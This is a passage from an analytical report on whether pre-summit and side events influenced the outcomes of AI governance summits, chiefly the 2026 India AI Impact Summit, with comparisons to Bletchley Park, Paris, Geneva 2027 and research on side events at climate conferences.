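The UN and its senior representative in India also planned a consultation on the UN's new global dialogue on AI governance. The UN office asked people to register by 14 February and warned that registration could close early if the room filled up. Anyone who wanted to speak had to complete a short form during the session. The UN wanted to hold the meeting in Delhi to learn how its dialogue could be linked with summits run by individual governments.

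### A civil society series on four continents

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) and the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at a Delhi law university, together held or contributed to six events before the summit. The Indian government recognised three of them. GNI's members include human rights groups, academics, investors and technology companies.

The recognised events were in Buenos Aires, Cape Town and New Delhi. The Buenos Aires event was a session in a longer workshop at the University of Palermo. The Cape Town event was about combining AI with digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as national payment networks and digital identity. The New Delhi event was a full day on putting AI safety into practice, particularly in the Global South. It shows that safety groups could get official status even though the summit had shifted its emphasis to development.

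The other three events were at the Internet Governance Forum in Norway, a Mozilla festival in Barcelona and a workshop in Geneva. The Norwegian meeting was in June, before the affiliation window opened. The Global Network Initiative does not say whether the partners applied for recognition of the other two.

GNI and its partner published what they learned in an "Insights Document", organised around five of the summit's themes, along with Global South leadership and the participation of groups outside government. They observed that AI's most immediate effects were appearing in places with many languages, few resources and high inequality. They planned to use the document at their own meeting on 17 February and in discussions at the summit. GNI names its co-hosts but not the source of the funding.

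### The second call, for the summit week

Organisers responding to the first call could also express interest in holding an event at the summit itself. IndiaAI then set up a separate competition for places in the official programme. Its *Call for Proposals Organizing Events at the India - AI Impact Summit 2026* opened on 15 October 2025 and closed a month later. Each applicant could submit one proposal.

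Competition for space made this call stricter than the first. Applicants had to provide a provisional list of speakers, with substitutes, and show that they had run similar events before. Sessions would usually last 60 to 90 minutes. IndiaAI offered meeting rooms for 100 or 200 people and auditoriums for up to 600, 900 or 3,000, but organisers paid their other costs.

Once accepted, organisers had to send IndiaAI weekly updates on speakers and preparations. IndiaAI could still move or cancel a session because of security, lack of space or other practical problems, and it would not compensate anyone. An organisation from Brazil or Kenya could book flights for its speakers and then lose the slot. Organisers also had to submit a report after their session by a deadline in the guide's timetable, but the timetable did not list one.

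The terms restricted content more clearly than those of the first call. Sessions had to be consistent with the summit's objectives and avoid "unlawful, defamatory, offensive, or inappropriate material". A speaker could presumably criticise AI policy within these limits, but "inappropriate" is vague, and an organiser who had already paid for travel had good reason to be cautious.

By 30 January the government expected around 500 events at Bharat Mandapam and Sushma Swaraj Bhawan, a government building, according to another report reposted by LexisNexis. That figure does not separate sessions chosen through the second call from those run by ministries, the summit's working groups or companies working with the government.

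Well-connected organisations could still appear many times despite the limit of one proposal, because they could be partners, speakers or funders in sessions that others had proposed. IDRC, the Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries, expected to be involved with its partners in more than 30 sessions, both official and partner-led. One was a half-hour event of the working group on AI for science.

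CPRG announced a series of events at venues across the city. Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that the speakers would include Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY; Anne Neuberger, a former American security official; and the head of Intel in India. On 17 February, CPRG held a conference on AI in Indian schools and universities. Asianet Newsable's *PadhAI 2.0* (2026) called it a "main event" of the summit. CPRG had held the first PadhAI conference in 2025, so this was another established event that became part of the summit.

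Other gatherings that week ran under their own programmes, including the GNI meeting and PAIRS, a symposium on participatory AI. On the evening of 16 February, the India International Centre, a Delhi cultural institution, held a discussion of multilateralism and AI in its auditorium and published a recording.

### Registration and crowds

Interest in the summit grew much faster than the available space. An undated AI Spectrum India report put registrations at 35,000. By the opening day there were over 250,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Over 2.5 Lakh Register for AI Impact Summit* (2026). The exhibition alone covered more than 70,000 square metres and had over 840 exhibitors.

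The official attendance of about 600,000 was more than twice the number of registrations on the first day. Many people may have registered later, or the organisers may have counted people once for each day they attended. Digital India also reported over 900,000 cumulative online views, which may include several by the same person.

Thousands of visitors filled Bharat Mandapam to capacity on the first day. LexisNexis' *AI Summit draws massive turnout on day one* (2026) describes "overwhelming crowds" and attributes the turnout partly to the months of pre-summit events. Krishnan told reporters that the organisers had spared no effort to make visitors comfortable. Neither report covers how many people were turned away or whether speakers and audiences had trouble reaching their sessions.

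The crowds meant that a start-up with an exhibition stand could meet thousands of potential customers. But a charity with a 90-minute session in a room for 100 people competed with hundreds of other sessions, and its audience had to get through the same packed building. Some of the best-known organisations had already held smaller meetings with Indian officials in the autumn.

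## Did the pre-summit events shape the New Delhi summit?

In its call for events, IndiaAI promised that organisers could "play an active role in shaping the Summit's deliberations and outcomes". Some organisers joined the deliberations by running or speaking at sessions during the summit week. There is much less evidence that they shaped the outcomes. The declaration cites no pre-summit event. The event whose subject most clearly reappears in it was a conference in Chennai that belonged to one of the summit's own working groups.

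### The seven working groups

The summit had seven working groups, one for each theme, and their products make up most of the declaration. India chaired every group, with other governments as co-chairs. Brazil and Japan co-chaired the group on safe and trusted AI, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Canada and Singapore co-chaired the science group, the Netherlands and Indonesia the economic growth group, and France the resilience group.

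Three of the Indian chairs were the most senior civil servants in their departments: Pankaj Agarwal (power), Abhay Karandikar (science) and Saurabh Garg (statistics), who led the group on access to AI resources. Debjani Ghosh, chair of the economic growth group, worked at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras chaired the safety group. The government said over 100 countries had taken part in the groups, but IndiaAI's web pages name only the leaders.

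Most of the meetings with a known date were scheduled for January. The safety group met in Chennai on 11 December. The human capital group was due to meet in Guwahati on 5 and 6 January, according to Northeast Herald's *Big AI decisions incoming*. IndiaAI's *Science Working Group* lists a meeting in Mumbai on 8 January, and the economic growth group met in Lucknow on 12 January. The resilience group planned to meet in Bengaluru between 16 and 20 January. The groups must have held other discussions too, because the government wrote that they had spent "several months deliberating" (Digital India's *India’s vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* (2026)).

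The near-final declaration that EU governments received on 10 February already listed products from all seven groups. Ideas from an autumn event could therefore have reached a group in time to affect its product, but those from an event at the end of January would have had less than two weeks.

Organisers had to send IndiaAI a report, but there is no public record of IndiaAI passing these reports to the working groups. IndiaAI did post short summaries of some events on the groups' web pages, where members could have read them. At least five of the 27 summaries on the economic growth page mention a white paper, either finished or planned. Another describes recommendations from an event run by the think tank ORF as "synthesized" for the summit's deliberations, but does not identify who received them.

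The same pages had a "Submit Your Ideas" box, which accepted up to 2,000 characters from anyone. On paper, this gave individuals at least as direct a route to a working group as an organisation had by holding a pre-summit event.

### The consultation came first

IndiaAI invited organisations to online consultations in the week of 2 June 2025, to inform the summit's "themes, deliberations, and outcomes" (IndiaAI, 2025). That was ten weeks before anyone could hold an affiliated event. Officials later said that consultations with organisations and citizens had shaped the themes. AI Spectrum India reported that, at the same briefing, they described the pre-summit events separately, as a way to bring in diverse perspectives and build momentum.

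The events could not have chosen the themes in any case, because IndiaAI's call for events already listed all seven.

Some organisations both held pre-summit events and took part in consultations with working-group chairs. IT for Change co-hosted a pre-summit discussion in Geneva about fair access to AI. According to its *AI development in India*, it also took part in three consultations with chairs, including one on access to AI resources. If an idea from IT for Change did get into the declaration, it more likely came through that consultation than through the Geneva event.

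### Six ideas and the declaration

| Event | Idea discussed | In the declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Chennai, 11 December | A shared repository of AI safety tools and benchmarks | Yes, as the Trusted AI Commons |
| New Delhi, 10–11 December | A repository of AI projects that have worked | Yes, as the Global AI Impact Commons |
| Delhi, 9 October | Using AI to make power and buildings more sustainable | No, only making AI itself more efficient |
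| Cape Town, 5 November | Combining AI with digital public infrastructure | No |
| Kolkata, 12 November | AI tools to reduce teachers' administrative work | No |
| Washington, 14 January | A framework for grading the risk of AI systems | No |

The two ideas that appear in the declaration were already working-group plans when the events took place.

### A repository changes its name

CeRAI, the IIT Madras centre that organised the Chennai conference, asked participants to discuss an open repository of datasets, benchmarks, tools, best practices and governance protocols. In the declaration, governments recognised a Trusted AI Commons with the same purpose, described in several of the same words: "consolidating technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices". The conference also had a closed discussion of governance guidelines, and the declaration mentions a voluntary guidance note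 from the same group.

This is the closest match between an event and the text, but it does not show outsiders changing the summit's plans. Ravindran chaired the working group and headed the school CeRAI belongs to. The group's Japanese co-chair, Yoichi Iida, was due to give a keynote. About 20 people could attend each of the two closed discussions in person, while the public listened to a panel in another room.

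The idea was also older than the conference. The agenda already called the repository the "AI Safety Commons" and listed it as the topic of the first keynote, by Peter Mattson of MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Participants may have improved the plan or persuaded more countries to support it, but the working group's drafts do not seem to be public.

The government's press office announced beforehand that the conclave's conclusions would "directly inform" the summit's outcomes (Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025)). The organisers said more cautiously, in a press release quoted in Careers360's *IIT Madras hosts safe and trusted AI conclave*, that the discussions were "expected to inform" the working group's contributions.

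The word "safety" in the Chennai proposal did disappear. Data Privacy Brasil was still using the name "AI Safety Commons" in slides from February 2026, but the declaration has "Trusted" in place of "Safety". The theme "Safe and Trusted AI" also became "Secure and Trusted AI". Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) noted in *For People, Planet, and Progress* that the declaration never uses the word "safety".

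The new wording was in the draft of 10 February, so the change came before the summit week. Nobody seems to have explained it publicly. A government may have asked for it during the negotiations, since Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025.

### Meeting the chairs in New Delhi

Carnegie India's two-day Innovation Dialogue had the unusually specific aim of producing ideas for the working groups and helping to inform their "zero drafts", the first versions of their documents. It took place a month before the economic growth group met in Lucknow. Ghosh and Garg spoke at a public session with Marisa Gerards, the ambassador of the Netherlands, which co-chaired Ghosh's group.

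The session covered several planned results, including a repository of AI's impact and a platform to help people find computing power. The repository closely resembles the Global AI Impact Commons, which the declaration describes as a way to copy and expand successful uses of AI. But the chairs were presenting plans they already had. The audience may have influenced the details, but we can't check this without the zero drafts.

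The declaration reflected other ideas from the public sessions less fully. Sunil Wadhwani, an entrepreneur and co-founder of an Indian AI institute, warned that AI was automating entry-level work in law, accounting and coding faster than new jobs were appearing. The conversation also included a call for massive investment in AI research centres in South Asia and Africa. In the declaration, governments took note of principles for reskilling workers and of a network of scientific institutions, but did not mention job losses or promise any money for research.

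### What Washington asked for

The organisers of a six-hour meeting in Washington on 14 January called it an "India AI Impact Pre-Summit". It is unclear whether IndiaAI had recognised the meeting, so it may have been a fringe event despite its name. Its convenors, Beju Rao, Uvika Sharma and Padmini Soni, published their conclusions in *Co-Creating the Future* (2026), which they offered to the summit as "a living input".

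Their most distinctive recommendation was the GIPA framework, which assesses an AI system by its generality, intelligence, power and agency. The reasoning is that a system that is both more capable and freer to act may be much more dangerous than either change alone would suggest, so it needs much stricter oversight. Participants also wanted AI systems to propose plans that a person would have to approve and ordinary, predictable software would carry out.

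The declaration contains neither proposal. It has no method for grading risk and no requirement for human approval. Instead, governments recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks", without specifying what these should include.

Timing may be part of the explanation, because the meeting came after at least four of the working groups had met and less than four weeks before the near-final draft. A detailed risk framework would also be out of place in a short declaration that dozens of governments had to accept. The safety group's guidance note was a more suitable place for it, so the framework's absence from the declaration does not show that anyone considered and rejected it.

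The Washington participants also called for better public understanding of AI, and the declaration mentions "increasing AI literacy". But in December, before the Washington meeting, officials had already described literacy as part of the human capital theme.

### Teachers, power stations and public infrastructure

ORF's event in Kolkata produced a recommendation to give teachers AI tools that reduce their administrative work and help them teach pupils of different abilities. The declaration supports education and vocational training in general but does not mention teachers. In February, when the declaration was already complete or nearly complete, ORF (2026) published a report on its 22 events. Any earlier influence would have depended on the summary sent to IndiaAI or on ORF's own contacts.

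The Climate Collective Foundation, an Indian non-profit, had better timing. It held a round table in Delhi in October on how AI could make the power and building industries more sustainable, and produced a white paper. IndiaAI listed the event on the pages of three working groups, including resilience. But the white paper addressed a different question from the resilience group, whose main concern from the start was the energy that AI itself uses, according to IndiaAI's *Resilience, Innovation, & Efficiency Working Group*. The declaration's section on resilience also deals with AI's own energy use.

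Digital public infrastructure is a more surprising omission. It was the subject of the Cape Town workshop, the Washington participants called it one of India's most powerful contributions, and India had promoted it at events abroad. Yet the declaration refers only to "robust digital infrastructure", without the word "public". If India could not get the subject into the text as host, or decided not to try, a workshop had little chance of doing so.

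### Places on the programme

Organisers had more success getting their subjects discussed at the summit. The Digital Impact Alliance, which ran the Cape Town workshop, held a session on AI and digital public infrastructure at the summit venue on 16 February (Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, 2026). The alliance may have won the place because of its workshop, but it also had to go through a separate selection process.

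On 20 February, CeRAI and four other organisations also followed up the Chennai discussions by launching a network for research on AI safety in developing countries. One of the four was Digital Futures Lab, whose founder, Urvashi Aneja, had been listed as a speaker in Chennai. The network's first projects include tests of AI systems in several languages and guidelines for buying AI. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission spoke in support, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*. The network could prove more useful than a sentence in the declaration, but its launch came a day after the date on the declaration.

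Including a subject in the programme did not make it more likely to appear in the declaration. On 18 February the Ada Lovelace Institute held a one-hour discussion at the venue about an international agreement on "red lines", things that AI systems or their developers must never do. The declaration contains no red lines, and everything governments noted in it is voluntary.

### The government's account

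The government credited the working groups with the summit's results. Eight days before the opening, its press office, the Press Information Bureau, issued *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a long guide to the groups. It describes each group's subject and India's achievements in it, but does not mention the pre-summit events.

In October, Google used a pre-summit event in Delhi to announce a $15 billion AI centre in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. The guide lists this investment among India's achievements under resilience but doesn't mention the event. A company with that much to spend would have had the government's attention even without the event.

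Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (April 2026) also attributes the policy documents to the seven working groups and five "Expert Engagement Groups". The opening essay in Singh and colleagues' collection for Carnegie India does the same. It lists the main results, including a charter on access to AI that 25 countries and organisations endorsed, but mentions no pre-summit event, not even Carnegie India's own.

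### What civil society groups said

The Global Network Initiative's final report gave a fairly positive account of its own work. It counted seven pre-summit events with the Centre for Communication Governance, four of which the government had recognised. An earlier account had counted six and three. The two organisations also helped 52 civil society leaders, most of them from developing countries, to attend the summit. This brought more people to New Delhi, but the figures are not evidence that the drafters used the organisations' recommendations.

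In *Reflections and Recommendations*, the Global Network Initiative recommended that organisers of meetings like the summit draw on workshops held beforehand, including those led by civil society. It also recommended creating "structured mechanisms", such as working groups, for outsiders to contribute to the agenda and the drafting. India already had working groups, but they had no dependable link to the pre-summit events.

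A coalition of digital rights organisations was harsher. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), it complained that the summit had not meaningfully incorporated recommendations from grassroots groups, including one for independent oversight. The declaration supports the complaint about oversight, since it does not create or call for any independent body. But the coalition was judging the whole summit, and the recommendations may never have gone through an affiliated event.

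IndiaAI could settle much of this by publishing the event reports, the working groups' early drafts and a list of which reports each group received. Without those records, only the drafters would know if an idea from a small event in Lucknow or Nairobi had changed a line in one of the groups' longer documents.

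## Do parallel events widen participation or take its place?

Few outside events have visibly affected a summit's texts, but they may still have helped or harmed the people the summit left out. Some critics think side events make an exclusive meeting look open, or give companies more publicity. Defenders reply that these events bring in people who would otherwise have had no part in summit week.

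### Breadth outside, decisions inside

The argument that outside events take the place of participation is that the host decides who enters the summit and what it discusses, and people at outside events cannot affect those decisions. In this argument, the host then cites the events as proof that it has listened, so it feels less pressure to let anyone else in.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, came close to making this argument about Paris. It complained that industry speakers clearly outnumbered civil society leaders and that no panel on the main programme dealt with discrimination or sustainability. It wrote that many groups were holding side events to make up for this, but that "an exclusive summit captured by industry interests" still could not claim to transform global policy. Amnesty International (2025) also criticised the role given to civil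 society and human rights activists in the main agenda.

Hosts control the guest list and the agenda. Writers from the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance argued in Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* that civil society has had only a limited role in shaping agendas or outcomes. They wrote that even in Paris, where some groups sat on committees, the committees' impact varied and access to the main summit was restricted.

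Britain did cite outside events as evidence of broad participation, for example in Donelan's speech at the Fringe. France fits the argument less well. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the French organisers based their claim of inclusiveness on the summit's own working groups and on consultations with 800 companies and civil society organisations. The people who took part in these had at least some contact with the summit's planners.

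The weakest claim is that hosts would have let more people in if there had been no outside events. The British government wanted a small meeting to keep the discussion focused, and that reason did not depend on there being a Fringe. In New Delhi, civil society groups had sessions on the official programme as well as events elsewhere in the city, so the outside events did not simply replace official participation. However, the official sessions did not give these groups a role in the drafting.

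Supporters of the Bletchley Park format reply that a small summit can achieve things a large one cannot. Several told Computer Weekly that bringing China and western governments together had been valuable. Julian David, chief executive of techUK, had wondered whether like-minded countries would do better on their own, but decided they would not. Russ Shaw of London Tech Advocates said people should not underestimate how hard it had been just to get those governments to attend.

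Outside events can reach people for whom there is no room in a summit's core discussions. Renaissance Numérique, which ran a side event in Paris, presented the two as complementary. It said the summit's organisers had invited some civil society groups into the core discussions, while side events offered "enhanced participation" to others.

The argument for keeping the summit small is weaker than it looks, because governments agreed most of the wording before the delegates arrived. India got 87 countries to endorse a declaration at a summit with hundreds of thousands of visitors. A small meeting may still have helped rival governments speak frankly, but a few more trade unionists would probably not have prevented that. Shaw and the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, wanted future summits to involve unions and other communities more.

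Connected by Data, which designed the People's Panel, acknowledged that deliberation timed to a summit might not make members of the public decision-makers, but wrote that it would give them a voice that could influence policymakers. An event like this can widen the discussion of AI without changing who makes the decisions.

The British government's planning papers might show whether the Fringe took the place of wider participation at Bletchley Park. The critics would have a strong case if officials turned organisations away and pointed them to the Fringe. If officials had drawn up the guest list before they knew about the Fringe, it cannot have been the reason they left anyone out.

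### Company money and the choice of subjects

Organisers need sponsors, venue hosts and sometimes clients, many of which are technology companies. Critics suspect that organisers therefore choose subjects and speakers the companies like, and that officials and journalists in the audience come away with the industry's view of AI.

Many people in Paris worried about corporate influence. Damini Satija of Amnesty International urged governments not to let corporate interests sway them at the expense of the people AI harms most. Euronews (2025) remarked on the "many fancy corporate side events".

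Neither was discussing the AI Fringe specifically, but the argument applies most easily to it, since its organiser advised technology companies and its partners included Google DeepMind. These commercial ties are well documented, but there is much less evidence that they affected the programme.

The Fringe's subjects do not settle the question. Lex Harrison, a director at Milltown Partners, told a Connected by Data discussion that the Fringe had set out to cover AI's present effects on society, and not only existential harms. Abeba Birhane argued that week that talk of extinction serves AI companies. If she was right, this was an odd choice for an event under their influence. But a bank or a consultancy that wants people to adopt AI may also prefer a discussion of jobs and skills to one about extinction, so the same programme could have suited both the campaigners and the sponsors.

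Connected by Data gave the most detailed defence of the arrangement. It praised Milltown's openness to the People's Panel, whose members later proposed a tax on employers. But the panel's named funders were not companies, and Connected by Data had a reason to be generous because it had needed Milltown's cooperation.

The speaker list offers some independent evidence. According to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest*, Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute gave a keynote on defining AI safety. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, took part in a conversation the same day, and Andy Parsons of Adobe spoke about verifying content. Neither Meta nor Adobe was a partner, so Milltown evidently did not reserve prominent speaking slots for the companies that supported the event, though large companies may have been welcome regardless.

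Critics of the industry spoke at the Fringe too, but some of the bluntest criticism that week came from Birhane and others at the AI and Society Forum, a free event that campaigners organised. The Fringe may have needed corporate partners to run for five days at the British Library, but the forum held a day of talks without the Fringe's help.

Sponsorship contracts and a list of the sessions that Milltown rejected would be the best evidence. Without them, researchers could compare the subjects and speakers at sponsored and unsponsored events over several summits. *Frames of Climate Change in Side Events from Kyoto to Durban* (Hjerpe and Buhr, 2014) traced how side events presented climate change over more than a decade of conferences, and researchers could do the same for AI.

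### Visibility and independence

A recognised organiser gets a logo, a place on an official list and perhaps one or two officials in the audience. The host sets the conditions for recognition and can withdraw it, so an organiser who wants to keep it, or to get it again at a later summit, has a reason to soften any criticism.

The French duty to promote the summit was the most obvious condition of this kind. A week before the Paris side events, Renaissance Numérique (2025) warned that limited funding, opaque selection and "the risks of instrumentalisation" made it harder for civil society to take part effectively. Instrumentalisation here presumably means officials using charities to make a process look good. Renaissance Numérique asked organisers to make their selection open and public.

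Renaissance Numérique's own experience in Paris was better than this warning suggests, because its recognised event openly invited criticism of the summit. But Renaissance Numérique was a well-established French think tank, and a small group hoping for a grant or an invitation might have been more careful.

People who favour recognition argue that an independent event has no way of getting its conclusions to the summit. The Observer Research Foundation expected its own pre-summit programme to reach the summit. Yadav and colleagues predicted that insights from its events would inform the discussions in New Delhi and contribute to the leaders' declaration, but their prediction is not evidence that the events had any influence.

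The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance made good use of official recognition. According to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*, their public meeting on 17 February was an official satellite event and had over 400 participants.

But the two organisations had been dealing with the Indian government since March 2025, according to the Global Network Initiative's final report. That was five months before India's period for affiliated events began. They also drew on the Centre's existing relationship with the government. These contacts probably did more than the logo to get them access, and may also have helped them get the logo.

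An unrecognised event may have no way to contribute to a summit even when its organiser has several. Groups without an affiliated event could respond to India's consultations, and some critics of the Paris summit knew members of its working groups. In Paris, recognised events gained little more than the chance to submit a report after the leaders had left.

One useful test would be to compare what an organisation said at its recognised events with what it said at its unrecognised ones. The Global Network Initiative held both kinds before New Delhi. A host withdrawing recognition because of criticism would be strong evidence for the critics. Tracing a recommendation from an event report into a draft declaration would be equally strong evidence for the other side.

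### What researchers have found at climate conferences

Researchers have studied side events longest at the conferences of the parties (COPs) to the UN climate treaty, the UNFCCC. Governments negotiate at these annual meetings for about two weeks, while charities, companies and universities hold hundreds of smaller events nearby. The UNFCCC secretariat's *Side Events* lists "legitimizing global governance" among the purposes of these events, along with spreading information, building skills and discussing policy.

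In *Functions of COP side-events in climate-change governance*, Hjerpe and Linnér (2010) used two surveys of more than 2,000 participants and organisers at COP-13 (2007) and COP-14 (2008). Every group found the events useful for its work, particularly people from Africa and other developing countries. They also found that new subjects had historically come up at side events before governments discussed them formally. They thought the events could make the process more legitimate by involving more people, but warned that organisations from rich countries might dominate. The sample was large, but people who choose to attend or run side events are more likely than others to think them worthwhile.

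In *The role of non-nation-state actors and side events in the international climate negotiations*, Schroeder and Lovell (2012) found that between 60 and 75 per cent of official side events at several COPs related directly to something under negotiation. They concluded that side events worked well for exchanging ideas and meeting people, but that there was no adequate framework for coordinating this work with the negotiations. A side event can therefore address a topic under negotiation and still have no influence on the delegates.

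The Breakthrough Institute's *Crashing the Party* summarises interviews with people who attended. It reports that slow progress had made the formal talks secondary for many of them, who valued the talks mainly for bringing everyone to the same place.

More recent studies describe a wider range of effects. *Beyond the formal spotlight* (Taillandier, Groen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 articles on side events at environmental negotiations, mostly climate conferences, and identifies 26 functions that side events can serve. The list does not show how often they serve each one.

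The follow-up study *Functions of side events in environmental negotiations* draws on field notes and daily reports by researchers who attended four sessions of the plastics treaty talks between November 2023 and August 2025. They concluded that side events may influence both the negotiations and what people do elsewhere, depending partly on format and timing. Most organisers and speakers still aimed at national delegates; in the researchers' view, they should pay more attention to effects outside the talks.

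Governance Across Borders' *Durban as a case in point* (2011) was less hopeful. It found that climate summits since 2000 had increasingly kept the field of climate policy going, possibly weakening the momentum needed for change. David of techUK similarly feared that AI summits might become "a showpiece every six months".

Some of these findings apply to AI summits better than others:

| Finding from environmental talks | Does it apply to AI summits? |
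|---|---|
| People learn and make useful contacts | Yes, because neither depends on a negotiation |
| Organisations from rich countries may dominate | Yes, because travel and visas cause the same problems |
| Side events have no adequate link with the formal process | Yes, and each new host has to create a link from scratch |
| New subjects come up at side events before formal talks | Partly, because a later summit might adopt them, but under a different host |
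| Side events may influence negotiations | Rarely during the summit, though an event held months earlier might |

The main difference is that delegates to a climate conference still negotiate the text after they arrive, so a negotiator can hear a proposal at lunchtime and raise it that afternoon. Delegates to an AI summit have two days, and the text is almost finished when they get there.

The climate talks also have a permanent secretariat and a settled system for admitting observers. An organisation that fails to get a subject discussed one year can try again with many of the same officials. The AI summits have no equivalent, so an organisation that learned how India's scheme worked has had to start again with Switzerland.

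Schroeder and Lovell's figure of 60 to 75 per cent is a poor guide to AI summits, because France and India recognised only events relevant to their summits' themes.

### Contacts, publicity and lobbying

Contacts from one summit can lead to a meeting with the next host. After its February events in New Delhi, the Global Network Initiative held an online workshop on 6 May 2026 with the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, which was planning the 2027 summit. More than 65 people from five regions took part, according to the initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). Swiss officials explained their plans and listened to what participants had learned from earlier summits.

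The workshop was much better timed than most outside events, because the officials said the summit's format, date and scope were still open. Participants wanted the summit to be based on human rights. They also asked for attention to present harms, such as biometric surveillance and the taking of data without consent, and for a public register of governments' and companies' commitments. Switzerland has since chosen prosperity and trustworthy use as the summit's two priorities, without explicitly naming human rights. The detailed programme will be a better test of whether the workshop had any effect.

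Some groups now follow the summits from country to country. PAIRS, the symposium on participatory AI that met in Delhi in 2026, plans to hold its third edition in Geneva on 19 June 2027, two days before the summit opens, according to the Social Science Research Council's *PAIRS 2027*. Other networks began at a summit. Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens' perspectives* reports the launch of one, the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI, in Paris. The launch shows that organisations were willing to join, but not that decision-makers will pay attention to citizens' conclusions.

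Publicity can matter even when the official agenda stays the same. Connected by Data reported that the arguments in the October 2023 open letter, which it had helped to coordinate, appeared in much of the press coverage of Bletchley Park. The letter reached the newspapers without an event or a sponsor. US vice-president Kamala Harris gave a speech in London the week of the summit about the near-term risks of AI, and Politico noted that it echoed the concerns of civil society groups. The White House was already working on these risks and had issued an executive order on AI days earlier, so the groups may have had little influence on the speech.

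Lobbying is harder to see because conversations at receptions usually leave no public record. A charity director and a technology executive might each spend ten minutes with the same minister, but the executive's company can have its policy staff follow up the next day, while the charity may have no policy staff. Networking at outside events is therefore likely to help companies more, even if everyone has an equal chance to attend.

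### What Switzerland has announced for 2027

The next summit will take place at Palexpo, a conference centre in Geneva, on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes a programme called Road to Geneva, with events and consultations for governments, businesses, researchers and civil society in the months before the summit. Organisers can announce their events on the summit's website.

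The first event had an unusually clear route for input to the Swiss government. The government invited ICT4Peace, a foundation concerned with technology and peace, to organise a workshop in Zurich on 1 April 2026. About 40 invited people attended, and two Swiss ambassadors involved in the summit helped to moderate. ICT4Peace's *Publication of the Report on the first Pre-event* also records 55 written submissions, 52 of them substantive. The foundation sent a report to the government's Tripartite Platform on 13 April, more than 14 months before the summit. The discussion was held under the Chatham House rule, so readers of the report cannot tell who made which proposal.

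Switzerland has also approved events less connected to the summit's decisions. C4DT, a research centre at the technical university EPFL, scheduled an official Road to Geneva conference for 10 November 2026 on how Switzerland could reduce its dependence on American and Chinese AI. C4DT's recommendations in *AI Sovereignty* were for a Swiss national strategy.

The Trust Valley Days in Lausanne, a two-day meeting of companies, start-ups, researchers and investors, also had the official label. The organisers presented 30 start-ups they had selected for a support programme. According to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), they plan to meet again on 7 October 2027 to follow up on the summit's discussions and commitments. Few organisers of outside events have set a date to review what happened afterwards.

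There will apparently also be official side events during the summit. In *Geneva Loading… Preparing for the AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss innovation network Swissnex and the Mercator Foundation Switzerland offered participants a role in one, after a week visiting AI companies and their critics in San Francisco. Most participants would receive 2,000 Swiss francs towards that week, and charity staff could apply for more. The programme was open only to people based in Switzerland.

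Participants in the May workshop had instead asked for money and visa support for people travelling to Geneva from poorer countries, and for space and funding for civil society side events. They also wanted a formal role in setting the agenda and an explanation of how officials used their contributions. The Swiss officials told them that hearing from the Global South was a priority, but the federal office's August announcement includes neither a travel fund nor a commitment to tell organisers what became of their proposals.
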